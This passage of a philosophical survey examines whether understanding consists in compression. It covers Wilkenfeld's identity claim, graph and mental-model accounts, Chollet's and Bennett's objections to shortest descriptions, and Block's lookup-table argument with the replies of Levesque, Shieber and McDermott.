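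Context sets the standard for understanding and the kind of information that counts. Wilkenfeld understands first-order logic (the logic of "all", "some" and the connectives) well enough to teach it, but a committee choosing between him and the great logician Alfred Tarski might say that only Tarski really understands it. Being able to list the fonts in a logic textbook does not count for either an examiner or the committee. But all the information of the relevant kind that a person could produce counts, including answers to questions nobody has asked.

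The object can be almost anything, such as a person, a painting, a theory or an event. While writing about the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand, Wilkenfeld remembered that it had helped start the First World War, but not who the archduke was or who had killed him. He inferred that the victim must have been important and the killers foreign, and found that he was right. The fact he remembered was the representation, and his ability to reason from it was the process. His earlier paper, *Understanding as representation manipulability* (2013), defined understanding by the ability to manipulate a representation in useful ways. He now thinks this definition is too broad, because a person might correct mistakes in a proof by a method more complicated than the proof.

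The definition counts the length of the representation but not the length of the process. A student could therefore drill a proof until reciting it became automatic, store only its title, and count as understanding it. The Hutter Prize avoids this problem by counting the decompressor. Counting the process would likewise rule out the student's trick, but it would also count an expert's years of training against her. A defender could spread what the training adds over all the proofs it helps with, just as one can spread a language model's size over all the text it compresses. How well someone understands one proof would then depend partly on how many others she could rebuild, which seems about right.

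Wilkenfeld is less committed to the requirement of accuracy. Philosophers disagree about whether eighteenth-century chemists understood combustion, since they explained it by the release of phlogiston, a substance that doesn't exist. Wilkenfeld had argued in *Muddy understanding* (2017) that accuracy makes understanding better, and he keeps the requirement until someone gives him a good reason to drop it. He does need some limit on falsehood, because in classical logic every statement follows from a contradiction, so a contradiction would otherwise count as a very short description of everything.

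Wilkenfeld uses the two-part code to measure description length, and he expects the choice of language to matter little if the data are rich enough. This gives little assurance for something as short as a single proof. No one knows how to measure the length of a description in a person's memory, either. Wilkenfeld hopes the account will eventually make understanding measurable, but calls this advantage speculative.

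### The logician, the student and Adam Smith

Wilkenfeld's most developed example is a proof that a system of logic is sound, meaning its rules never lead from true premises to a false conclusion. A logician who understands the proof can't recite it, and would word it differently each time she wrote it out. She remembers the plan, which is an induction on the length of a derivation. One shows that the shortest derivations preserve truth, and then that adding a step by any of the rules doesn't change this. She can work out the rest from the plan, the rules and her experience with other inductions.

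When Wilkenfeld was in graduate school, another student memorised an entire soundness proof so that he could write it quickly in an exam. If he had forgotten even one trivial step, he would have been stuck. The logician can get stuck too if she forgets the system's rules or how induction works, but she can rebuild far more from what she remembers.

The logician clearly understands the proof better. It is less clear that her better understanding consists in storing the proof more briefly, because she could probably also find an error in it or adapt it to another system. Wilkenfeld replies that such abilities usually accompany understanding but aren't required for it. A logician who never made mistakes and believed there was only one true logic might never correct or adapt a proof, yet would still understand it. On the by-product view, the first logician can store the proof so briefly because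 she already understands it.

Wilkenfeld's historical example is Adam Smith's *The Wealth of Nations* (1776). A school textbook can state its main principles of supply and demand in a few pages, and a reader who remembers them can work out much about an economy without memorizing many facts about it. Wilkenfeld, for instance, is fairly confident about what will happen to oil prices when a hurricane hits the Gulf Coast. Most of Smith's ideas had been around for years, so the gain in understanding came from describing known things better. The example also shows how understanding can come in degrees, because some people derive more from the same principles. Smith saw that they led to the problem of monopolies, which some of his later admirers overlook.

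A critic could say that Smith's principles give understanding because they are useful, and that their shortness is incidental. Wilkenfeld answers that a person who understands can deal with new cases, and that it would be odd to say someone who can derive one new consequence of a theory understands it as well as someone who can produce whole new proofs. He argues that if it matters how much a person can produce from a given stock of information, then compression matters too. This is a good reason to value generating information over merely having it, but it gives less reason to prefer the shorter of two theories that both handle every new case a person will ever meet.

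### Does understanding always simplify?

Physicists explain gravity by the curvature of space-time, and heat by the motion of vast numbers of molecules. Both explanations look more complicated than what they explain. Wilkenfeld replies that the complexity is in the world, and that what a person has in mind when she understands heat is much simpler. In most contexts she needs the general principles by which moving molecules produce heat, not the theorems of statistical mechanics. He supports this by arguing that if the mental state needed to understand a complicated thing fits in a person's mind, it is a simplification, and if it doesn't fit, it can't be what people mean when they say that she understands.

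The dilemma shows that people can understand a complicated world only by leaving things out or storing them compactly. But it just sets an upper limit on how large a representation can be. If two representations both fit comfortably in someone's memory, the longer one might give the better understanding.

### Objections that Wilkenfeld considers

Wilkenfeld excludes shorthand for runs of similar symbols in a proof because people could hardly ever use it, though he says surface patterns sometimes matter. Knowing that the next patch of paint is probably blue helps a viewer understand Picasso's *The Old Guitarist*, and an artist might study a painting's colours to learn why it provokes a strong reaction. But the exclusion depends on how human memory works, and people do use memory tricks. If a student found one that let him reproduce the whole soundness proof, he would produce the same information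 as the logician. To maintain that the logician understands the proof better, Wilkenfeld would have to hope that the trick took more bits than her plan, or count other proofs that only she could produce.

The appeal to context also doesn't settle the case of Wilkenfeld's daughter, who knows only that his meeting ran long. Context can set a standard for understanding low enough for her to meet, but she might meet it without compressing anything.

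On Wilkenfeld's account, people with excellent memories can still understand, because storing facts doesn't prevent anyone from also having a short way to derive them. He knows the multiplication table up to 12 by heart, and he can also work out products by repeated addition, as his daughter does while she is learning. Having the table memorised then frees him to understand algebra. He adds in a note that even God could understand in this way, since a mind that held everything would hold the compressed versions too. But someone with perfect recall and no shorter representation would, on his account, understand very little.

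Scientists who need computers pose the opposite problem, because they can't produce the results in their own heads. Wilkenfeld thinks that they still understand a good deal, because they know what kind of result to expect, know the theory well enough to set up the calculation, and can remember the answer afterwards and reason from it. The astronomer Saul Perlmutter understands a certain type of supernova largely because he remembers calculations that he couldn't repeat unaided. People also still say that a scientist understands a subject when the scientist's computer has just frozen. On Wilkenfeld's view, someone who knows only which button to press understands almost nothing, because the machine does the unpacking. This reply assumes that the machine isn't part of the person's mind, a question Wilkenfeld leaves for later work.

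Wilkenfeld's largest concession concerns 22 data points scattered around a quadratic curve. A quadratic has three coefficients, while a polynomial of degree ten has eleven and can bend closer to the points. To recover the data exactly, someone who remembers the quadratic must also remember 22 errors, and Wilkenfeld thinks this makes the degree-ten polynomial the shorter description. Yet most people would say that the person who remembers the quadratic understands the data better. He accepts that the degree-ten polynomial gives more understanding of "these data and no other". The quadratic gives more understanding of their place in the wider world because it predicts new points more accurately.

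He may have conceded too much. A polynomial of degree ten won't usually pass through 22 points, so it needs 22 corrections as well, though smaller ones. If the true curve is quadratic and the errors are random, fitting k coefficients leaves squared errors roughly in proportion to 22 − k. Under the usual bell-curve model of errors, the eight extra coefficients therefore save about

(22 ÷ 2) × log₂(19 ÷ 11) ≈ 9 bits

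on the corrections. At ½ log₂ 22 bits each, the same rule of thumb that gave 5 bits for the biased coin, they cost about 18 bits to write down. The quadratic would then be the shorter description even of these data and no other.

The concession still matters in principle. A complicated and false rule could, by chance, give the shortest description of 22 points, and Wilkenfeld would have to say that it also gives the best understanding of them. He can fairly answer that people usually want to understand what produced the points rather than the points themselves. But then he has to measure the length of the description over a much larger body of facts, most of which nobody has observed, and a short description of the observed points is only evidence about that larger body.

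### The restriction to persons

Wilkenfeld defines understanding only for persons. He says that AI researchers who try to build computers that understand are usually trying to imitate human understanding. He sees it as an advantage that his account depends on how people actually process information.

Requiring that compression be useful to a person avoids many counterexamples to the identity claim. Wilkenfeld doesn't have to credit gzip with a slight understanding of English, or Chinchilla with understanding the speech recordings it compressed well. But if the account excludes machines by definition, it can't be used to argue either that a language model understands or that it doesn't.

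One could extend the account by counting a compression as understanding for any system that can unpack it. But computers can easily unpack symbol patterns, so the shorthand that Wilkenfeld excluded for people would count as understanding for a computer, and gzip would qualify again. Alternatively, one could require a machine to compress in ways that a person could use. That would exclude gzip, but also a machine that had found a better theory of the weather than any person could hold in mind. Neither extension is attractive, and a defender who wants a better one would need to say what is good about human ways of compressing, apart from the fact that humans use them.

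### Understanding as a compressible graph

Wilkenfeld also leaves open what form the representation takes. Morales Carbonell (2023), in *Compressing Graphs*, proposes that it is a graph, a set of points joined by links. The points and links can stand for almost anything, such as events and their causes, or statements and what follows from them. He borrows an argument from the philosopher Georgi Gardiner about two robots that have the same information. One stores it as a list, while the other also stores the connections, rather like hyperlinks. Gardiner argues that the second robot is in the more valuable state, and that the first could never match it by adding more statements to its list.

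In the full model, a person has one or more internal graphs and the ability to use and change them. The model also includes the structure of the thing understood, treated as an external graph, and a mapping between the internal and external graphs. With this model, one can distinguish several ways one person's understanding can be better than another's. It may match the external graph more accurately, cover more of it, or have more links. It may also be more robust, meaning that one would have to remove more links before the graph split into disconnected pieces. Wilkenfeld's definition does not treat most of these separately.

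One method of compressing graphs closely resembles a two-part code. A graph with four points, a, b, c and d, might have links between a and b, b and c, a and c, and c and d. One can list these four links, or record that every point is linked to every other except for the pairs a–d and b–d. The saving is small here but grows quickly with the number of points. If 100 people all know one another except for two pairs, a full list of acquaintances has 4,948 entries, while the short version has one rule and two exceptions.

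Morales Carbonell distinguishes this kind of compression from summarising, which keeps only the features that matter for some task. The distinction is a useful correction because people who understand something often remember its main structure and lose details for good. Wilkenfeld's logician, for instance, doesn't recover the exact words of any earlier proof. A summary can serve a task as well as an exact encoding, but one can judge the summary only by asking what it is for.

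Morales Carbonell also denies that more compression always means better performance. If a graph is stored as a table with a cell for every pair of points, anyone can see at once whether two points are linked. A list of each point's neighbours is much shorter but makes the same check slower. He therefore suggests that how well someone understands depends on the graph's structure as well as on how far it is compressed, and that structure may sometimes matter more. This weakens Wilkenfeld's claim, since two people with equally short representations could then differ in understanding.

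He acknowledges that the model has limits. Nobody has a complete description of the external world to compare with a person's internal graph, so one can judge how much the graph compresses only by comparing it with other representations. The model also rules out very little, because points and links can stand for anything. Whether human minds store what they understand in this form is a question for psychology. Having a suitable graph is only a necessary condition for understanding, and he offers no full theory of when to say that someone understands.

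But he doesn't restrict the model to individual people. An internal graph could be spread across a group of people or built into a physical device, and he suggests that the model might help us design systems that can understand. A machine with the right kind of graph and the ability to use it would be in what he calls an "understanding-like" state.

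## The view that compression is a by-product of understanding

Morales Carbonell suggests that the structure of a person's internal graph may matter more than its length, which is close to the view that Queloz and Beckmann defend. On this by-product view, to understand something is to have a mental model of it. They take this notion from the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who in 1943 described something in the mind that has a similar "relation-structure" to the process it stands for. A novice driver may know to pull over when the temperature gauge is in the red. A mechanic also knows that fluid circulates between the engine and the radiator and that a faulty thermostat can block it, so she can work out which repair will help.

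The model allows compression because it can be used to predict. For example, someone who knows nothing about the weather needs 24 symbols to report whether it rained in each hour of a day. Someone who knows that a cold front brings six hours of rain can send just the hour when the rain began, plus any exceptions, and a receiver who knows the same rule can fill in the rest. But the sender would know just as much about cold fronts if she sent no reports, so her knowledge doesn't consist in sending short ones.

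### Kepler and the stenographer

Johannes Kepler reduced two decades of Tycho Brahe's planetary observations to three laws: planets move in ellipses with the Sun at one focus, a line from the Sun to a planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times, and planets farther from the Sun take longer to orbit it. Given these laws, a few numbers describing a planet's orbit can replace pages of coordinates. Queloz and Beckmann compare Kepler with their stenographer, who shortens Brahe's catalogue by abbreviating recurring terms, which would teach nobody anything new about the heavens.

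Kepler can work out from a few sightings where Venus will be on later days, which the stenographer cannot do. The stenographer's shorthand can shorten another text in the same notation, but it would stop working if Brahe's catalogue were rewritten in a different one. Kepler's laws would be just as useful after the change.

Queloz and Beckmann treat the zip file the same way. A zip program shortens a document by finding repeated strings and giving common symbols shorter codes. These patterns are real, which is why Delétang and colleagues could use gzip to generate data, but they are patterns in the characters, not in the document's subject. Queloz and Beckmann therefore don't have to credit gzip with a slight understanding of English.

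They call compression "promiscuous" because compressors can use very different structures to shrink the same data. One should therefore ask which structure a given compressor has captured. A language model may have captured relations among the things people write about, or only relations among their words. As with the book about the tides, we can't tell which from the length of the compressed file.

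Patterns in a notation aren't always shallow. In 1913 the logician Henry Sheffer showed how to define "and", "or", "not" and the other connectives of propositional logic from a single one, written ↑ and meaning "not both". Jean Nicod later found a single axiom from which the whole system follows. But ordinary reasoning gets longer in this notation, because "A or B" becomes (A ↑ A) ↑ (B ↑ B). Someone using it to reason about the world saves bits on the model, L(M), but adds more to L(D|M), though Sheffer's discovery was still an advance for anyone who wants to understand logic itself. Similarly, a program that has captured English grammar has found something deeper than one that has only counted which words follow which, even if neither has captured anything about the world.

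### Why people's models are simple

Queloz and Beckmann also ask why people distinguish those who understand from those who merely succeed. They answer that people constantly have to decide whom to trust and learn from, usually after seeing very little of what the other person can do. A pilot's record in good weather is a poor guide to how she will fly in a storm. Asking her a few searching questions about how the aircraft works is quicker than assembling a longer record, and a better guide to robust competence, the ability to keep succeeding when cases are new, varied or difficult.

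They infer from this that four pressures shape the models people form. A model has to predict well. It has to fit in a person's memory and be simple enough to reason with. The person must also be able to demonstrate it quickly, as a physician does when explaining a diagnosis, and to teach it to students. Prediction alone could favour ever more complicated models, while the other pressures favour simple ones. Queloz and Beckmann think that the limits of memory rule out only very complex models. They attribute the preference for a few elegant principles to the need to win trust and to teach.

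They express the balance as a quantity to minimize:

L(D_future | M) + λL(M).

This is the length of a two-part code for future data, where λ is the weight given to simplicity. A physicist looking for a unifying law may set λ higher than would an ethnographer interested in what is particular to one culture.

Nobody can measure code lengths on future data, so people minimize the same sum on past data. With λ = 1, this is the MDL principle. But a model can compress past data by exploiting a coincidence that won't recur. A larger λ guards against this by penalizing every extra detail more heavily. Queloz and Beckmann conclude that the statistical and social reasons for keeping models simple converge.

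They push in the same direction, but they needn't call for the same λ. In *Quantifying Overfitting along the Regularization Path for Two-Part-Code MDL in Supervised Classification*, Zhu and Srebro (2025) calculated how badly minimizing this sum can do at sorting cases into two classes. Suppose a short rule exists that is wrong 10% of the time. With λ = 1, the method can settle on one that is wrong almost 28% of the time, however much data it has. This is the worst case over every possible code and source of data, so ordinary problems may go much better. If λ grows roughly as the square root of the number of examples, the error falls to 10%. If λ grows as fast as the number of examples, the method can do no better than a coin toss.

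The λ that prevents overfitting therefore depends on the amount of data, while the λ that makes a theory teachable depends on the student. With 100 times as much data, a λ that grows with the square root of the amount of data is only ten times as large, so it becomes worth using ten times as many bits for the same gain in accuracy. A learner with enormous amounts of data has little statistical reason to keep its model short enough to explain.

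This helps explain what Queloz and Beckmann call opaque understanding, which is accurate prediction by a model too complex to communicate. They expect it wherever accuracy matters most, and give large climate models and many deep learning systems as examples. They contrast it with the elegant understanding of Newton, whose few laws cover moons and comets as well as planets, and with the schematic understanding of a historian, whose simple models of political and economic pressures predict events only modestly well.

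In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) trained a neural network on 262,144 points calculated from a one-line formula for a surface with a peak and a crater. The network used 697 parameters to approximate the smooth surface with flat pieces, none of which corresponds to a term in the formula. Freeborn argues that deep learning systems often have real understanding, because they capture regularities and predict from them, but that this understanding is "fractured". Their competence is spread over fragments that are each reliable locally, when a few general principles might have covered everything. Being fractured is different from being opaque, since a model could be too complicated to explain and still be unified.

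A model's opacity is also different from its length, although Queloz and Beckmann count ease of storing, demonstrating and teaching a model all under L(M). Nicod's axiom is very short, but almost nobody can reason with it. The short descriptions of large networks that Qiu and colleagues found don't make the networks easier to explain. A model seems communicable when people can unpack it in their heads, a condition Wilkenfeld includes in his definition.

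### How far this departs from the identity claim

By Queloz and Beckmann's definition, having a "structure-sensitive mental model" that helps to predict and compress data is both necessary and sufficient for understanding a domain. They therefore accept half of the identity claim, that nothing can understand a domain without the means to compress data about it. They also come close to accepting the other half, since they hold that all compression reflects sensitivity to some structure. A defender of the identity claim could adopt their question about which structure a compressor has captured, and say that understanding the planets means compressing planetary data by using the structure of planetary motion. Queloz and Beckmann would have little to object to in this version of the claim.

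The remaining question is whether understanding is the state that makes compression possible or the compression itself. On the by-product view, the engineer who found a lead insert in the biased coin has a model that would save bits on tosses made without the insert, even if nobody ever makes those tosses. A defender of the identity claim can reply that understanding is the *ability* to compress such data. Both sides then describe the engineer in the same terms and disagree only about which part of the description to call understanding.

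The disagreement would be larger if "structure-sensitive" excluded some good predictors. If two systems agree on the probability of every outcome, they also give each message the same code length. If only one of them understands, the difference must lie in how they arrive at those probabilities. Queloz and Beckmann say that a model must preserve enough of the domain's relations to support prediction, explanation and reasoning about what would have happened otherwise. This requirement mostly lists what a system can do with the model, which fits poorly with their insistence that understanding is a way a mind is organised and not a kind of performance.

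They also grade depth of understanding by how compressed the model is, how accurate it is, and how wide a range of data it covers. From Brahe to Kepler to Newton, all three improved together. But a neural network might forecast the weather more accurately than a meteorologist's equations while being far longer, and the definition gives no way to decide which provides the deeper understanding.

### Practical wisdom

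Another objection is that some understanding may not be compressible. Aristotle's person of practical wisdom sees what to do in a particular case without applying explicit rules, and many philosophers have thought that the deepest understanding can't be put into principles.

Queloz and Beckmann reply that people needn't be able to state their models. A chess grandmaster's sense of a position shows in her play even when she can't put it into words. They add that a wise person doesn't store every detail of every predicament she has met, so she must have kept something more compact that helps her see what matters in the next one. They also count her expectations about which considerations are relevant and what would mend a relationship as predictions. They accept that practical wisdom is less compressed than physics. But they think philosophers keep looking for ethical principles, even though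 Aristotle said that wisdom is hard to capture in principles, because people still have to teach and justify moral judgments.

The point about unstated models is convincing. They also argue that practical wisdom must involve compression because it transfers to new cases, but this is less clear. A person could handle a new case by remembering many old ones in detail and doing what worked in the most similar one. She would need a good sense of which cases are alike, which is a kind of model, but she wouldn't need a shorter record of the cases.

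### Whether the shortest account of the past is the best one

François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) gives an example in which the longer record does better. A program has to learn which numbers on a line are labeled "true". It receives two examples, −0.75 (false) and 0.15 (true), and one of the shortest rules that fit them is "true if above zero". The rule fails on the next number, −0.1, which is labeled true. A program that had stored both examples and copied the label of the nearer one would have been right, because −0.1 is 0.25 from the true example and 0.65 from the false one.

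By itself this doesn't prove much, because if −0.1 had been false, the short rule would have won. A better argument for Chollet is that once the short rule has failed, someone who kept the examples knows that the boundary lies somewhere between −0.75 and −0.1, while someone who kept only the rule doesn't know how far to move it. Chollet claims more generally that preparing for an uncertain future means keeping information that has been useless so far, and that this works against compression. He imagines a ten-year-old who has learned only the simplest behaviour that would have won the most candy to date, and who would cope badly with anything new.

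Chollet also defines a task's "generalization difficulty". He takes the length of the shortest program that turns the shortest solution for the training cases into one that handles the test cases, and divides it by the length of the shortest solution that handles the test cases. If the shortest training solution already handles the test cases, the difficulty is zero, and on his account the task doesn't require intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) criticizes him for proving no theorems with these definitions and calls the formalism unconvincing. His argument about keeping information doesn't depend on the definitions.

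The argument doesn't count against lossless compression, which discards nothing. A two-part code for Chollet's examples would contain a rule and whatever else was needed to restore the examples exactly. But Queloz and Beckmann identify understanding with having the model, and they allow the rest of the code to be lost. Setting λ high enough to make the model teachable could remove exactly what an unfamiliar case will require. Their formula accounts for this in principle, since it scores models on future data, but nobody can consult those data when deciding what to discard.

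In *The Optimal Choice of Hypothesis Is the Weakest, Not the Shortest*, Michael Timothy Bennett (2023) argues for choosing the hypothesis that fits the known cases while ruling out as little else as possible. He calls this the weakest hypothesis, and it need not be the shortest. A claim can be short and still rule out nearly everything, as "All things are blue crabs" does.

In his formal counterexample, each possible outcome is a set of letters. The known situations allow three outcomes, two of them correct. Two hypotheses pick out exactly the correct ones. One is that a correct outcome contains z, and the other is that it contains both j and k. The z hypothesis is shorter, but it rules out all three of the additional outcomes that could come up in new situations, while the j-and-k hypothesis allows two of them.

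Each of the three new outcomes may be correct or incorrect, which gives eight possibilities. Bennett assumes all tasks are equally likely, and his formula counts the possibilities in which a hypothesis rules out no correct outcome. That count is four for the j-and-k hypothesis and one for the z hypothesis. Each further outcome a hypothesis allows doubles its count, so the weakest hypothesis always has the highest count.

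That count is more lenient than Bennett's definition of success, which requires a hypothesis to pick out every correct outcome and no others. If all three new outcomes come up, each hypothesis meets that standard in exactly one of the eight possibilities, so weakness gives no advantage. Under the lenient count, a hypothesis that ruled out nothing would also get a perfect score, even though it would not help in choosing what to do.

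His experiments are better evidence. A program received some of the 16 strings that make up a small table of binary addition or multiplication, and had to find a logical rule that reproduced the whole table. With 14 examples of addition, the weakest rule that fitted them succeeded in 68% of trials and the shortest in 24%. With six examples, the weakest succeeded in 11% and the shortest in 10%. Across both operations, the weakest rule succeeded between 1.1 and 5 times as often as the shortest. These are tiny problems, and the results may depend on the language in which the program wrote its rules.

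Bennett (2024), in *Is Complexity an Illusion?*, bases a further argument on that dependence on language. In a language with a separate word for every possible fact, any rule would be one word long, so length could not distinguish good rules from bad ones. Bennett accepts that simpler rules tend to generalise better in practice. He explains this by arguing that goal-directed processes such as natural selection favour vocabularies in which weak, versatile rules have short forms, so shortness would accompany success without causing it.

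Defenders of short descriptions can answer that Bennett's assumption about tasks leaves out their beliefs about the world. According to *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity*, choosing the shortest description agrees, under certain conditions, with Bayesian reasoning that starts by giving higher probabilities to hypotheses with shorter programs. Those starting probabilities are sensible if the world is mostly orderly but not if every task is equally likely, although in that case there is also very little to learn. In Bennett's example, when all eight possibilities are equally likely, the outcomes already known to be correct give no information about the other three.

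## The lookup-table argument

In Chollet's example, a program that stored two labelled numbers and copied the nearer label did better than one that had found a short rule. A lookup table is the extreme case of storage. It holds an answer for every possible input and only looks answers up, so it never has to generalise. If there are finitely many possible inputs, a big enough table can match any system's answers. If the table understands nothing, then correct answers alone can't prove that a system understands.

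### Block's machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block used a lookup table to argue against the idea behind Turing's imitation game, that a machine is intelligent if it can converse as people do. He first strengthened the idea, because judges are sometimes gullible and a machine might pass once by luck. In his version, intelligence is the *capacity* to give sensible replies to any sequence of remarks. By "intelligence" he means having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than someone else.

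People can type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour. Block imagines a large team of programmers listing every one in which the second speaker's replies are sensible, perhaps by asking what his Aunt Bertha would say. A simple machine stores the list. When the judge types sentence A, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the judge answers with C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, and types the fourth sentence of one of them. A more compact version stores a tree, with a branch for each thing the judge might say and a single reply on each branch.

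The machine can reply sensibly to anything, but Block concludes that it has "the intelligence of a toaster". Whether behaviour is intelligent must then depend partly on the processing that produces it. He doesn't say what the right kind of processing is, beyond a certain "richness", and he doesn't think he has to. If a definition of life implied that paper clips were alive, one could reject it without having a better one.

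The machine seems stupid partly because its wit belongs to other people. If it makes a good pun, somebody on the team thought of the pun first. Block compares it to a man who plays two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. But he adds in a note that borrowed wit is a secondary problem. A table that came into existence by cosmic accident would have no authors and would be just as unintelligent, because it would still work by using an enormous memory and only the most elementary processing.

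### The Summation Room

Intuitions about a table of conversations are hard to check, because nobody in 1981 could say what a program for sensible conversation would look like. In *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?*, the computer scientist Hector Levesque therefore replaces conversation with addition. He is arguing against John Searle's Chinese Room, where a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in it by following a book. In Levesque's Summation Room, a person who can't add has to use a book to produce the sums of lists of twenty ten-digit numbers.

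Book A has ten billion chapters, each with ten billion sections, each with ten billion subsections, and so on for twenty levels. The first number on the list gives the chapter, the second the section, and the last leads to an answer of up to 12 digits, which the person copies out. The book needs (10¹⁰)²⁰ = 10²⁰⁰ entries. Levesque takes it as uncontroversial that someone who uses Book A isn't adding, even if they have somehow memorised it.

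Book B is a pamphlet containing four procedures:

1. Look up two digits in a 10 × 10 table, which gives 12 for 7 and 5.
2. Combine a digit with a three-digit number by using the table three times. For 7 and 085, look up 7 and 5 to get 12, and keep the 2. Look up the 1 and the 8 to get 09, and keep the 9. Look up the two remaining 0s to get 00, and keep a 0. The answer is 092.
3. Go down a column of twenty digits, using the second procedure to combine each digit with the running total.
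4. Start with the rightmost column, write down the last digit of its total, and carry the other two digits into the next column. At the leftmost column, write down all three digits.

Three digits are always enough for a column, since twenty nines make 180 and the carry is never more than 19.

Levesque says that a person who memorises Book B has learned to add. The person takes the numbers apart, recalls the answers to very small sums and combines the results, which is what adding is and roughly what schools teach. They may not know that they are adding, or even have heard of addition, just as someone can speak Alice's first language without knowing that it is hers. With perhaps one more page, Book B would also handle lists of any length and numbers of any size, whereas Book A contains nothing to extend.

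A person can use a large table and still be adding. Levesque imagines a device that stores the sum of every pair of ten-digit numbers, 10²⁰ entries in all. A person who uses it to work down a list of twenty numbers, keeping track of the carries, is adding in base ten billion. But if the task were only to add two ten-digit numbers, the same person would just be looking up the answer. The difference is whether the person has a procedure for building answers out of parts.

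### A threat to prediction and a case for compression

Block's argument applies to language models if the table stores probabilities instead of replies. Suppose a predictor reads at most some fixed number of words at a time. One could list every possible text up to that length and store beside each the probabilities that the predictor gives for the next word. L(D|M) would be the same for the table and the predictor. This is a problem for Sutskever's argument from the detective story, because the table would predict the culprit's name as accurately as a system that had followed the plot.

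The two books differ in the length of the model, L(M). Each of Book A's answers takes about 40 bits, so the book is about 4 × 10²⁰¹ bits long. Book B is a few thousand characters long, or tens of thousands of bits. Someone who thinks understanding is compression can therefore say exactly what the table lacks, which Block could not. A defender of the by-product view can say that the table lacks a model of how numbers combine and is long as a result. The example is a problem only for people who judge understanding by predictions alone.

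Dowe and Hajek (1997), in *A computational extension to the Turing Test*, proposed adding a compression requirement to the test. As McDermott (2013) describes the proposal in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, a machine would have to pass with a program of reasonable size, so that it must have compressed information about the world. A table of conversations would fail. Dowe and Hajek accurately described a later version as "non-behavioural", since a program's size is an internal property. They therefore concede Block's main point. Block had said the same of a similar suggestion, that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly without needing resources that grow exponentially with the length of the task.

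### The function and the mechanism

A requirement of "reasonable size" needs careful wording, because Book A has a very short description. A program consisting of Book B's procedures and a few extra lines of code could go through all the possible lists in order, apply the procedures to each and print the answers. This would take more than 10²⁰⁰ steps, but Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time, so the Kolmogorov complexity of Book A's answers is at most some tens of thousands of bits.

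This kind of complexity is a property of the function, the pairing of every list with its sum, so it is the same for any two systems that compute that function, however they work. If giving answers with low Kolmogorov complexity were enough for a system to understand addition, the user of Book A would understand it too. A compression requirement that excludes the table must apply to the mechanism, meaning what the system stores and runs.

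Any limit on a system's size must also cover the memory it uses while it works. Otherwise a machine could meet the limit by starting with the short program, then print all of Book A and look up every answer. If the machine generated only the entry it needed, it would be following Book B.

The same distinction applies to the short descriptions of neural networks that Qiu and colleagues found. These descriptions show that a short recipe can produce the network, but a short recipe can also produce Book A. Having a short description therefore doesn't establish whether the network gets its answers by combining a few reusable steps.

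The complexity of the table in Block's machine depends on how the replies were produced. If the programmers chose at random among several equally sensible replies for every entry, no short program could print the whole table. If one short program generated all the replies, a slightly longer program could print the table. The machine would look up replies in the same way in both cases.

### Whether the table could exist

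Checking whether a machine meets Dowe and Hájek's requirement seems to mean opening it up and measuring it. Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, argues that a judge can establish much the same thing by talking to the machine. Each extra bit of conversation doubles the number of conversations a lookup table has to cover, so a table stored in N bits can cover conversations of only about log₂ N bits.

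Shieber supposes that the accessible universe is a memory holding one bit in every cube 10⁻³⁵ metres across, the smallest scale at which physicists think storage could make sense. That comes to at most 10¹⁸⁴ bits, which he rounds up to 10²⁰⁰. English carries roughly one bit per character, so the table would cover about log₂ 10²⁰⁰ ≈ 664 characters, or about 130 words, which take less than a minute to say. Even if the universe held 10¹²⁰⁰ bits, the table would cover only about 800 words.

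Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, drops the generous rounding and lowers the estimate to 37 seconds for a table the size of the universe. The limit falls to 27 seconds if a signal from the farthest part of the store must be able to arrive before the test ends. A memory a mile in radius that held a trillion bits per cubic centimetre could cover less than six seconds of the test.

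A judge can try only a few conversations, though, and a much smaller table might happen to contain them. Shieber answers by calculating how likely this is. Suppose a machine can handle no more than half of all possible conversations, and the judge draws 100 at random. The chance that the machine does well on more than 75 is below about 1 in 500. The chance that it does well on more than 750 out of 1,000 is below about 1 in 10²⁷.

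Real judges ask predictable questions, such as ones about the weather or the machine's childhood, rather than drawing at random from everything a person could say. A table of common questions would therefore do far better with them than Shieber's figures suggest. His argument works best for a judge who tries to be unpredictable, as people who write new tests for language models do.

Block had anticipated the objection that the table would be too large. He estimated that there are 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations of a hundred sentences, but replied that his machine only has to be logically possible, because he was refuting a claim about what intelligence *is*. Shieber accepts this, and his own conclusion is about evidence for intelligence, so the two positions are compatible. If a table could predict perfectly in some possible universe, then predicting well and understanding are different things. But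 in the actual universe, a system that predicts well over a wide enough range of new cases can't be a complete table, so it must have compressed something.

Block also suggested that a hybrid of a fairly small tree and a set of conversational tricks might be feasible. McDermott doubts this. He estimates that a judge who can type up to 500 characters at a time has about 10³⁶⁷ possible remarks, so fifty exchanges would require more than 10¹⁸⁰⁰⁰ branches. Tricks can reduce this number. If the judge says that her name is Pradeep and asks the machine to remember it, a full table needs a separate set of branches for every name she might have given. A program can store the name and use one set of branches with a blank for it. But that is ordinary programming, and a machine with enough such tricks to get through an hour of unrestricted questions would no longer be obviously stupid.

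### Whether the table could have a mind

McDermott's main argument is that Block can't simply assume the full table has no mental states. Setting conscious experience aside, he asks us to suppose that a program models Aunt Bertha's mind and that it has mental states if she does. The program reads a remark, works out a reply from its stored knowledge, updates that knowledge and starts again.

McDermott then rewrites this program using steps like those compilers use to make software faster. He replaces the single instruction to read a remark with a separate branch for every remark the judge could make. Within each branch, the remark and the program's knowledge are fixed, so the compiler can work out the reply in advance and replace the reasoning with an instruction to print it. It does the same for each later remark until the hour runs out. The result is Block's table. The original program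 stored the name of Aunt Bertha's husband, Herb, in one place, but the table has no store of knowledge and repeats "Herb" in a vast number of separate replies.

The behaviour never changes during this process, and McDermott sees no plausible point at which the program would stop being intelligent. He concludes that if the original had mental states, the table has them too.

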